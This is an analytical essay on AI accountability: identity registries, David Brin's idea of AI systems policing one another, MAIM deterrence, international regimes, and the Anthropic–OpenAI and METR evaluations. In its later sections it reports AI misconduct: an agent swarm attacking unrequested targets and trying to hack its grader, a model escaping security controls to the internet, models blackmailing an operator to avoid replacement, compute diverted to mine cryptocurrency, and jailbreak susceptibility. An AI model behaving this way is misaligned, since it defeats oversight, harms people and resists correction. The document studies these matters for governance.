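Huntington's register is mainly a tool for thin identity, and a workable version would probably have to be limited to that. It could register MedBot as Dr. Doe uses it at Acme and require Acme to log the copies.

### Federated registers

Hundreds of registries would need a long time to start recognizing each other's entries. Huntington recalls that Boeing, where he once worked on identity systems, took a year to start accepting its airline customers' logins, because Boeing and the airlines had to agree on legal terms and procedures as well as software. Two designs from 2026 avoid part of this problem.

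Christopher Drake, who runs an identity company called 1id.com, wrote the internet draft for an agent identity registry, *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026). The draft copies the domain name system's division of labor. Its governance authority corresponds to ICANN, which sets policy for web addresses. Its registry operator corresponds to Verisign, which keeps the master list of names ending in .com. Its registrars, which compete to enroll agents, correspond to retailers such as GoDaddy.

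In April, Drake allowed for several registry operators and promised that "no single organisation controls identity issuance". By late October he had reduced them to one for the whole world because of the copying problem. At his two highest levels of assurance, an agent must prove control of a physical security chip or token, and each device can support only one identity, ever. A person who wants 1,000 such identities needs 1,000 devices, but with two independent registries she could enroll every device twice. Several operators could share the work, but they would still have to keep a common list of used devices. Drake had set out to avoid a central component, so his change is good evidence that any register which makes identities scarce needs one.

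He tries to make the center harmless. An agent can change registrars without the old registrar's consent, and a successor to the operator could take over its records from a protected backup. Nobody can delete an identity or revoke it as a punishment. If the governance authority expels a dishonest registrar, all of the registrar's agents lose their current credentials until they find a new registrar, but the authority cannot single out one agent.

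Under Drake's proposal, the Ohio hospital would see MedBot's permanent identifier and the strength of the hardware behind it, but not Dr. Doe's name, because Drake keeps operators' details out of the central record and doesn't require an agent to have a human operator. After the wrong dose, each hospital would have to decide for itself whether to refuse MedBot. A court could not strike off a dangerous agent, just as a government could not erase a dissident's. Drake's security chips would not identify which copy of MedBot was to blame, because he gives an identity to the accountable actor and not to every running instance.

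The system is also at an early stage. The only registrar Drake lists is his own, as are both services that accept its identities. A rival draft from June, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), applies existing login standards to agents instead of creating new protocols. Employees of OpenAI and the identity-software company Okta helped write it.

Estonia's plan is based on permissions. On June 17, 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal for "AI ID codes" that would let an agent act for a person, company or organization within set limits. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), a user could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a certain amount. This deals with MedBot's change of function better than Huntington does, because Dr.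 Doe could let MedBot read scans and forbid it to change doses, and nobody would have to reassess its identity mid-session.

The Estonian state would remain at the center, though its job would be narrower than Huntington's non-profit's. Estonians already use a state-backed electronic identity for public services, and *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a page from the country's information system authority (RIA), describes future agents that could apply for permits on a person's behalf. A hospital in Ohio would have no duty to honor an Estonian code. Michal said that it must be clear "who is ultimately responsible", but ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* points out that the government left open when the scheme would start and who would be liable for an agent's mistakes.

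### Identity and blame

Even a perfect register would list many dangerous systems, as Drake accepts. In May, he called his registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department" and wrote that an agent with only a software key but years of good behavior has earned more trust than a new, unproven agent with the best hardware. An official identity could even do harm if people mistook it for a seal of approval, as many once did with the padlock that browsers show for sites with a web certificate.

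Nobody can punish or reward an agent unless they can identify it. Euractiv's *Estonia to give digital identities to AI agents* recalls a case from February 2026, when an AI agent anonymously published a hit piece on the owner of an open-source software project. The owner could not sue an unknown operator, and other websites could not refuse an agent they had no way to recognize. A register would have helped only if the site that hosted the hit piece had refused unregistered agents.

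Identifying the human behind an agent is probably enough for most of today's agents. EU law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, so a person or company must be held responsible for any harm they do. This works less well as agents act for longer without supervision, because people cannot prevent actions they don't know about.

The agent itself can be punished only if it has something to lose. A hardware security key costs perhaps $60, so 1,000 false identities would be expensive for a spammer. But a fraudster who expects to steal $10,000 can throw the key away afterwards.

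Arbel and colleagues therefore propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and the law recognizes its actions only if they carry the company's secure digital certificate. The AI managers need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they have reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Companies whose managers choose badly lose their assets and fail. Over time, each surviving company should behave like a single agent with coherent goals, and the law would not have to decide which copies belong together.

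*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2026) also considers corporation-like persons, but for AI systems that are already individuated. Arbel and colleagues create the legal person first and let individuation follow, which is the more promising approach to software that can copy itself. But bankruptcy takes time to eliminate badly run A-corps, and patients could suffer in the meantime. An owner could also give an A-corp so few assets that it had little to lose, as people already do with shell companies.

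Damages can deter an A-corp only if someone notices the harm and traces it to its source. The same is true of MedBot, because a wrong dose would look like any other entry in the hospital's log until someone questioned it.

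## The case for AI systems that police one another

David Brin's proposal is that another AI should question it. A rival diagnostic agent with access to the hospital's log could read every line, and Brin wants it to earn something when it finds a wrong dose. He made the argument most fully in WIRED in 2023, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Rivals have restrained powerful people far better than sermons, moral codes or rulers' good intentions.
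2. Markets, science, democracy, courts and sport organize that rivalry, under rules that limit cheating.
3. Human regulators will be too slow to keep up with advanced AI.
4. Other AI systems will be able to keep up, and the right rewards will make them want to.
5. People should therefore set AI systems to expose one another's misconduct.

Brin argues for the first three at length and mostly assumes the fourth.

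The first premise rests on a view of human error that Brin set out in *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, a 2009 essay for the technology-ethics think tank IEET. He wrote that everyone is deluded about something and that careful reasoning might cut a person's errors in half, or even a hundredfold, without eliminating them. But people have different delusions, so a critic can often see a mistake that its author can't. Moral codes help less, because clever people find ways around them. While writing a novel set in Isaac Asimov's fictional universe, where built-in laws forbid robots to harm people, Brin concluded that a superintelligent machine would learn to get around such laws as a lawyer does.

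Brin supported the second premise in *Disputation Arenas*, a law journal article from 2000, by explaining what the successful institutions have in common. Each gives rivals somewhere private to prepare, such as a laboratory or a lawyer's office, and then makes them confront each other under rules, at a conference or a trial. He thought the internet was excellent at giving people private places to prepare but poor at making them confront each other. People gathered with those who already agreed with them, and decisively refuted claims soon came back.

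### Three futures that Brin rejects

Brin complains that most people in the AI industry assume one of three futures, and sometimes all three in the same paragraph. In the first, about three dozen companies and governments, including Google, Beijing and Goldman Sachs, keep control of the systems they build. Brin compares these owners to feudal lords in castles. In the second, software copies itself into every corner of the internet, like the monster in the 1958 film *The Blob*. In the third, everything merges into one supreme system like Skynet.

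Feudalism lasted for thousands of years and was miserable for nearly everyone, but Brin doubts that AI castles, where systems are kept isolated, would last. In May 2026, a cloud company was offering such isolation by running Google's Gemini on a disconnected server that loses the model when unplugged. Brin warned that isolating AI systems gives them a reason to escape, and that the few that managed it would be the ancestors of all the rest. This is a good argument against relying on isolation forever, since one escape could undo many successful containments. It is a weaker argument for his own plan, because an AI with a registered identity and many rivals watching it might also prefer to escape.

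Brin objects to endlessly copied software because nobody can hold it accountable. If a court punishes one copy, the others carry on. A single supreme system would leave nobody to contradict it. Brin also borrows Vint Cerf's point that none of the three could ever become citizens. A bank's AI would vote as the bank wished, and a program that copied itself could cast unlimited votes.

Brin instead proposes a limited number of separate AI systems that compete under rules. He gives little attention to a more mundane possibility, in which thousands of companies run AI systems that never become independent and ordinary law holds the companies responsible. He would probably answer that this arrangement cannot last once the systems are much smarter than their owners.

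### From identity to reward

Brin argues that AI agents must be individuals before incentives can hold them accountable. In the comments on *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (2026), a reader told him about a framework in which agents bid for tasks and build up reputations, and Brin replied that it still needed such incentives. He draws on the example of early life, which put membranes around cells, after which evolution could favor some cells over others.

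Each powerful AI would keep what Brin calls a Soul Kernel, a small part of itself that stays in the memory of one computer while the rest could run anywhere. He compares the kernel to the driver's license in a person's wallet. Before dealing with an AI, a bank would "ping" (query) its kernel to confirm the AI's identity. Brin wants identity tied to hardware because he expects future AI systems to forge any identity that consists only of code, and he doubts that even a blockchain would stop them. A weaker system could do without a kernel if a stronger one vouched for it.

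The AI researcher Ben Goertzel challenged the hardware requirement on a Mindplex podcast during the 2024 US election campaign. If an identity depends on a physical object, he said, then whoever can send men with guns to that object controls the identity. He would rather trust cryptography. Brin sees the physical location as part of the appeal, because he wants to be able to say of a rogue AI, "I know where her chip is". But a dictatorship could use the same knowledge to seize an honest watchdog.

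Neither a ping nor an entry in Huntington's register shows that an AI is honest. To judge its honesty, the bank needs a history of complaints and rulings, which somebody has to keep.

Customers, whether people, companies or friendly AI systems, would enforce the system by refusing to deal with any AI that did not verify itself. Brin expects such refusals to spread faster than legislation. An AI that lost its kernel would have to find another trusted host, offer a plausibly improved version of itself, or live as an outlaw. Goertzel pointed out that politics would divide this system, because American businesses don't accept Iranian or North Korean identity documents. He also suggested a precedent in the rules that require financial firms to know who their customers are. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance broke those rules, but its customers did not abandon it for being lax, and the US government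 had to prosecute.

Finally, Brin has proposed status as a further reward for AI systems that expose wrongdoing, alongside memory and processing power. In his notes in *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026), he would let only the very best systems call themselves "I", and only after they had criticized one another's worthiness. On the Mindplex podcast, he said that people should keep control of electricity and chips for another 20 to 30 years so that they have something to bargain with.

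### A fraud, from detection to exclusion

Suppose an AI called Harrow sells drought insurance to farmers in Kansas. A policy pays out if a farm gets less than 200 millimeters of rain in the growing season. The farmers' banks have checked Harrow's kernel, which is in a Denver data center. One year Harrow adds 15 millimeters to every rainfall figure. A farm that had 190 millimeters now appears to have had 205, and Harrow rejects the farm's claim.

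One farmer asks Plover, a competing AI, for a quote and shows it her rejection letter. Plover notices that Harrow's figure is higher than the one from a nearby public rain gauge. It collects 60 rejection letters from other farmers and finds that Harrow's figure is too high in 57 of them. Plover publishes the comparison under its own verified name, so that others can hold it responsible if the accusation is false.

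Harrow replies that rejected claims are a biased sample. It rejects a claim when the rainfall figure is high, so honest measurements that happen to err upward will tend to be among the rejections. This defense is plausible, and most farmers could not assess it. Someone has to make Harrow hand over all its records, including those for the claims it paid, to test it. The defense fails if Harrow's figure is too high in 380 of 400 policies, paid and unpaid alike.

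Brin declines to say who would do this. He joked in WIRED that he was not a being "capable of applying scales of justice to gods". In Kansas the job might fall to the state insurance commissioner, the kind of human regulator he expects to fall behind.

After the ruling, banks that ping Harrow find the fraud in its history and refuse its payments. The owner of the Denver computer can also evict Harrow's kernel. Plover receives its reward and probably gains many of Harrow's customers.

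The reward would need to be set carefully. If an investigation uses 1,000 hours of Plover's processing time and a successful accusation brings it 50,000, Plover gains on average whenever the chance of success is above 2 percent. It could gain even if 19 of every 20 accusations failed. A penalty of 50,000 hours for each failure would raise the break-even point to 51 percent, but Plover would then have no incentive to report a fraud it rated 40 percent likely. Brin has not proposed a penalty for false accusations or explained how he would set one.

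### From cameras to machine minds

Brin first applied the idea to people. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he argued that cameras would spread no matter what anyone did and that the important question was who could watch whom. He told Techstrong TV (2026) that either Big Brother controls the cameras, or citizens control them and can hold anyone who violates their lives to account.

The Foresight Institute contributor who traced the idea to Moravec's *Mind Children* reasoned that a superhuman AI would probably resemble an organization of human-level AIs on the inside. Designing one would therefore partly involve making good individual AIs and good societies of them.

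In a 2009 essay, Brin applied his own argument to AI. He imagined "a great diversity of mega minds" that argued politely, under civil rules, while ordinary people looked on. He wanted to give AI systems rights on practical grounds, since systems with a stake in civilization might join in its mutual criticism. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, a survey of AI research he wrote in about 2017, he added that the minds should have diverse designs and compete fairly in the open. Neither essay explained how anyone would tell one machine mind from another. In 2023 he proposed the Soul Kernel to fill that gap.

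Brin self-published *AiLIEN MINDS* in March 2026 so that he could update it almost every month. By then his argument relied more on evolution. In his notes on ChatGPT's review, he wrote that accountability among AI systems can work only by copying nature's methods of individuation and selective reproduction. Well-behaved systems would get descendants as well as processing power.

He has also widened the identity requirement. In WIRED, he required a kernel only for the most capable systems, which he wanted "in limited numbers". The license he called for in the Techstrong TV interview would cover every running copy of a system. That would help investigators trace a fraud, but billions of licensed copies would be too many to know one another's reputations, as rivals in a small society do.

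The book's last chapter returns to disputation arenas. In a summary that Brin called accurate, Anthropic's chatbot Claude describes them as formal contests to test AI systems and policies, which could end in victory, compromise or a useful stalemate. The summary was part of Claude's critique of ChatGPT's review, and Claude offered the critique as a small example of one AI checking another. The example is poor evidence because Claude had already read Brin's notes, which identified many of ChatGPT's mistakes.

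The assumption that AI systems will want to take part has drawn criticism since 2009, when the writer Michael Anissimov replied to Brin that many possible minds would not care about an invitation to join society. Humans care because they evolved in groups. The Foresight contributor answered that the advantages of civilization are so great that AI systems will have no rational choice but to join. Processing power is probably a better lure than citizenship, since it is useful for almost any goal. Brin's survey cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's prediction that advanced AI systems will seek resources even when they obey their original instructions. But an AI can also steal processing power. In May 2026 Brin reported that an agent linked to the Chinese retailer Alibaba had quietly diverted computing resources from its own training to mine cryptocurrency.

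### Is it the only thing that ever worked?

Brin often says that reciprocal accountability is the only method that ever worked, but his book includes an exception. In an excerpt published in Metro Silicon Valley, *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, he accepts that the 1975 Asilomar moratorium on genetic engineering succeeded. Nearly all major laboratories paused for about six months while scientists and officials agreed on safety procedures, which he thinks worked for almost half a century. The laboratories did this by consensus, without a rival first catching them doing something dangerous.

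Brin replies that the important players in 1975 were few, known, transparent and mature, and that none of the necessary conditions exist for AI, because there is too much money to be made and some of the work happens in secret. He is probably right about the money and the secrecy, but today's frontier developers are also few and well known.

Rivalry has also failed in places that had the institutions it depends on. Under segregation, the American South had elections, courts, newspapers and competing businesses, yet for decades white officials kept most Black citizens from voting. The institutions did not check one another because the people who ran them wanted the same thing. In 1957, nine Black students could attend Central High School in Little Rock only after President Eisenhower sent federal troops. Brin could fairly answer that civil rights lawyers had pushed the federal government to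 act by winning in court. Even so, local rivals had not corrected the abuse, and a stronger authority had to step in.

Medieval Europe had many rival lords, but Brin told Goertzel that their holding each other accountable was "insufficient". Brin makes a more defensible version of his claim in *Anticipating Artificial Intelligence*, where he says that rules never worked well until former serfs, slaves and subjects had the means to hold the powerful to account. On this view, a society needs both rules and rivalry, because rivalry makes the rules effective.

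One reader of the 2009 essay objected that people understand checks and balances too poorly to copy them. The reader argued that Americans revere democracy too much to have ever collected data on where it fails, that their system keeps decaying into two parties, and that a world with only two powerful AI systems would not be very safe. The reader also suspected that competing elites often live off the public instead of protecting it.

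Brin's partial answer in *Disputation Arenas* is that a society can benefit from mutual criticism without fully understanding why it works. The immune system has no map of a healthy body. It relies on many kinds of cells that detect different threats, so one may catch what another misses. Drivers at a four-way stop use nods and glances to work out who goes first, without a police officer or a theory of traffic. But Brin admits that the four-way stop fails in some cultures, so it depends on habits that AI systems may not share. People also developed those habits through many small accidents, while nobody has yet tried a society of powerful AI systems, where the first accident might be large.

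### Who referees?

Brin wants competition between AI systems to be regulated. According to the Potomac Institute, a policy think tank, he says that people have only ever enjoyed the benefits of competition when it was regulated. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he wrote that "some entity has to create the regulations" because competitive systems otherwise collapse quickly.

For now, he expects politics to supply the rules, with people competing to find good policies and then cooperating to establish them. Democracy is therefore both one of his five arenas and the source of rules for the other four. Countries do work this way, but it puts legislatures back in charge of AI, which conflicts with his third premise that they cannot keep up.

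He could avoid the contradiction if the rules were general enough. On the Mindplex podcast, he said that regulators fall behind because they are obsessed with technical details, and that they should create incentives for fair dealing instead. A soccer referee doesn't have to play as well as the players, but does have to be able to see the fouls. An old law against fraud would have covered Harrow's case, but the Kansas commissioner could detect a violation only with the power to demand Harrow's records.

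In the longer run, Brin imagines that AI systems might create an "overmind" to lightly supervise their own competition. He notes that the Chinese Communist Party also believes a small group at the top should oversee competition below, but he criticizes the party as too hierarchical. This brings him much closer to supporters of a central agency, since they now disagree about how much power the top should have. He doesn't say what would keep the overmind's supervision light. He mainly hopes that AI systems will look at an apparently empty universe and conclude that centralized civilizations stagnate. That hope is slender, because there are many other possible reasons why nobody has found aliens.

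### Rivals of equal strength

Brin wants his AI systems to have "relatively equal competitive strength". A much weaker AI might not detect a stronger one's deception, or might not risk reporting it. But the rewards he proposes for successful accusations would tend to make the rivals less equal. If each success increased an AI's processing power by 5 percent, 15 successes would double it, and the extra power would make the next success easier.

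As a remedy, Brin proposed in July 2023 that AI systems that grew larger and behaved well reproduce by dividing into smaller ones, which could go on competing fairly. He admitted that this part "could be tricky". A large AI would have to agree to divide, or someone would have to force it, as the US Supreme Court forced Standard Oil to break up in 1911. The smaller systems might also share the original's goals and blind spots, which would make them poor critics of one another. Goertzel raised a similar problem with voting: a very rich AI could build a factory and produce a billion robots that voted as it wished.

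Equality may be hard to achieve even at the start. In his May 2026 update, Brin quoted an argument that defending against AI attacks requires equally advanced AI, and that "Parity itself has become expensive". He took this as support for his book. But the expense could leave few systems able to serve as watchdogs. Until competitors matched Anthropic's Mythos, for example, none of them could have checked it on equal terms.

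Brin's best answer is that weaker rivals can join forces. He told Goertzel that young male Cape buffalo form their own herds and hunt lions. Goertzel worried that 10,000 AI systems, unlike 10,000 people, could merge into a single mind. Brin replied that a merged mind would have nobody to criticize its delusions. That is a good reason to stay separate only for an AI that values correction more than power. Goertzel also thought that an engineered mind might learn to avoid delusion without rivals. He still considered mutual accountability very important in the early period, when AI systems are allied with competing groups of people.

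### A public that cannot follow the argument

Brin conceded in 2009 that most citizens already don't understand disputes about science, policy or finance. They watch experts argue and feel reassured that someone is checking. He expected people to watch AI systems the same way.

Agreement among competing evaluators can be falsely reassuring. Before the 2008 financial crisis, three large rating agencies competed to grade mortgage bonds, and all three gave top grades to bonds that later failed. An outsider would have seen three experts agree, but the banks that sold the bonds paid for the grades, so an agency that was too strict risked losing business to the other two.

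In the Techstrong TV interview, Brin suggested that people hire "white hat" AI systems to protect them from malicious ones, just as they would hire a lawyer when another lawyer attacks them. A Kansas farmer could ask her AI system whether Harrow's defense made sense. This would help her a good deal, although clients often can't tell whether their lawyer is any good, and in court they also have a judge who knows the law.

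Brin also likes to settle disputes with bets. When someone denies that the oceans are becoming more acidic, he offers a wager on the measurements, judged by a panel of retired senior military officers. This method requires someone to choose the officers. Although a bet would work well for something easily measured, such as rainfall in Kansas, it would work badly for an accusation that an AI is secretly planning something, because the proof might arrive only when the plan succeeds.

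## Mutual monitoring by states and companies

Brin's machine watchdogs are still hypothetical, but governments have long spied on their rivals' weapons programs, and companies routinely take apart each other's products. Several proposals would build AI governance on these practices. They differ mainly in how hostile the monitoring is, ranging from a state threatening to wreck a rival's data center to a company giving evaluators a desk and a computer but keeping the right to redact parts of their report.

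### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the leading states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project meant to give one state dominance over the others. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also co-wrote two books on AI with Kissinger, *The Age of AI* (2021) and *Genesis* (2024). Allison, another of Kissinger's co-authors, hoped that talks between Washington and Beijing would lead to an agency, whereas Schmidt's plan could work even if the two governments never signed an agreement.

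A state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence project. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain a military advantage that nobody can counter, such as a way to find the submarines that carry other countries' nuclear missiles. The threatened state would therefore want to act before the project succeeds. It might begin by secretly sabotaging a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data center. The rival's leaders can foresee this, so they have less reason to start. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

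Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on what its spies believe about a project that has not yet harmed anyone. MAIM can work only if states can see each other's projects, can disable them, and understand what would provoke an attack, and critics have questioned all three conditions.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that spies who watch chips and buildings may miss an advance in algorithms or see a threat that isn't there. Suppose one in 50 large projects is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency recognizes 90 percent of such bids but mistakes 10 percent of harmless projects for one. For every 50 projects, it would raise about six alarms, and about five of them would be false.

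Under the MAIM proposal, states would make their data centers more transparent to one another, which should reduce false alarms but would also show a rival where to strike. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a defense of the proposal by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, argues, among other things, that AI companies are poorly protected against foreign spies, so a rival would probably learn of a dangerous project even without an agreement.

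Sabotage might also achieve too little. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state. If each operation sets a project back by three months, the saboteur has to succeed four times a year to stop it, and the victim learns from each success which weakness to fix. Bombing would do more damage, but analysts at RAND, a policy research organization, warned that attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centers could start a much larger war.

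The paper's answer is an escalation ladder, a series of responses that states describe to each other in advance, most of them well short of war. It also proposes building data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would cause fewer casualties. Leaders would then hesitate less to attack, which would make the threat more believable but also make an attack more tempting.

Red lines are harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, and the leading state can always say that its project is for medicine or trade. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at AI systems that design their own successors without human researchers, and they point out that Cold War red lines were often vague too. Their line is in a sensible place, because a project that crossed it might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to respond. But it is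 hard to tell whether a project has crossed it, even from inside the company, as evaluators at Anthropic found in 2026.

MAIM is more convincing as a prediction than as a plan. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence probably would try to sabotage it, and leaders should expect this. But the result might not be peaceful, and Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement only "potentially stable". To keep powerful AI from terrorists and small hostile states, they propose tracking advanced chips and stopping smugglers instead of relying on MAIM, much as Belfield does.

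### No single body on top

Most countries could not sabotage a superpower's data center, and few would want to depend on those that can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, describes a more peaceful way to do without a central agency. Klein and Patrick expect a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject, none of which is in charge of the others. They thought the search for a single institution had already faded, less than a year after OpenAI's founders had asked for something like an IAEA.

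Climate policy works this way, through several bodies that cannot give each other orders. One UN body reviews the science, another convenes the treaty talks, a separate fund pays for projects in poorer countries, and a coalition of large cities makes its own plans.

Klein and Patrick give three reasons to expect the same for AI. First, governing AI involves very different jobs, and an institution good at summarizing research may be bad at military diplomacy. Second, the right membership varies with the job. Almost every country should have a say in how the world shares the benefits of AI, but a few capable states may be able to agree on security when all 193 UN members cannot. Third, governments can start with voluntary principles and build on them later, without first negotiating a treaty.

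They sort the work into four functions. The last column below applies their argument about membership to each one.

| Function | Early effort | Who would plausibly take part |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | A report by experts that 28 countries commissioned at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit | As many governments as possible, with independent scientists |
| Norms and standards | UNESCO's ethics recommendation, and the G7's code of conduct for developers | All countries for broad principles, and smaller groups with companies for technical rules |
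| Sharing the benefits | China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for help to developing countries | UN agencies, poorer countries and the companies that own the technology |
| Collective security | The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which the United States and China both acknowledged catastrophic risks | The few states with advanced AI |

The prediction has held up fairly well. By late 2026, the UN had a scientific panel with no power to inspect, six American companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, with no single body in charge of all three.

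Klein and Patrick admit that such a system can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that a government that dislikes one institution can turn to a more favorable one or create its own. They cite cyberspace as a warning, because disputes among the major powers have fragmented its governance.

A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, illustrates the gaps in a regime complex. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading it. In a regime complex, the scientific panel could explain how this happened, a standards group could recommend stronger containment, and a security forum could discuss what to do next time. But none of them could make OpenAI hand over its records unless governments gave it that power.

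Overlap provides some mutual checking. If a UN panel softened a passage about a Chinese laboratory to keep Beijing involved, a G7 report could still include the criticism. This check is much weaker than the one Brin has in mind, because the report's writers would gain little from catching the laboratory, while a competing company would gain more.

### Two competitors test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both released their results on August 27 under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Each company gave the other access through its ordinary API and relaxed some of the safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet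 4.

Anthropic mainly looked for harmful behavior in simulated situations, with an AI agent playing users who tried to provoke such behavior. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude or o3 to help simulated users plan biological weapons or terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 flattered or agreed with users too readily at times. All the models, including Anthropic's own, sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator who was about to replace them. Overall, Anthropic judged that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models.

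OpenAI tested whether Claude models would follow a developer's rules when a user pushed against them, and they did well. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, so they made few false statements. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more questions and got more wrong.

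Anthropic's praise of o3 is probably the most trustworthy of these findings, because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. Its criticism of GPT-4o deserves a little more caution, since a company may design tests around problems it has already fixed in its own models. Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison.

The exercise was also out of date by the time its results came out, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, and neither was tested. Competitors with access only to public models would also miss dangers that appear inside a company before release, however quickly they test. For example, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model had evaded security controls and reached the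 internet without permission.

Each company could also end the other's access at any time. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off a different group at OpenAI for breaking its terms of use. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said this was unrelated to the joint testing, and researchers at both companies wanted to do more of it. But the exercise was a pilot, and neither company was obliged to repeat it. By the fall of 2026, both were bringing in outside evaluators.

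### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had thought slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. His September 2026 essay gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been greatly speeding up the development of its successors since about that summer. The agent swarm also worried him, because he thought a similar but more capable one might take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

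Amodei wants the industry to "pace the frontier", which means continuing to train models but improving them slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He proposes three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

| Step | Who has to agree | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's | Each company for itself | A team from the nonprofit METR has worked inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed up four outside assessors |
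| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally risky | Amodei has outlined a federal law, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared standards |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States, its allies and China | The US–China hotline |

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for competitors. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If Anthropic says it is holding a model back, OpenAI cannot check the claim, but an evaluator with a company login might be able to.

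Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access in October and named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees have access to Anthropic's equipment, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into those categories.

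METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 of its staff and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The public cannot judge this estimate for itself because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

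The evaluators did expose a difference between Anthropic's public and confidential risk reports. The public report in August put the speed-up that AI gave Anthropic's research at less than a factor of two. The confidential version, which METR could read, called it plausible that the true figure was higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

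In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. By the end of November, Anthropic had said that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. METR may have influenced this conclusion, or three more months of progress may have led to it.

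This is better evidence for outside monitoring than the 2025 exercise, because METR compared what Anthropic told the public with what it believed privately, and published the difference. No competitor could have made that comparison from outside, but readers still have to trust METR's account of what it saw.

METR's uncertainty is a problem for MAIM. Its staff had Anthropic's data and the cooperation of its researchers, but they still could not tell whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A foreign spy trying to judge whether a company had crossed the line into automated research would usually have much less information.

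### What Anthropic has slowed down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reported measures beyond the use of evaluators. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training run from November to at least January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

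Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a company completed a frontier model every 120 days and all progress stopped during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by only 12 percent, and 90 days by 75 percent. In practice, progress would continue because older models could still help with the research.

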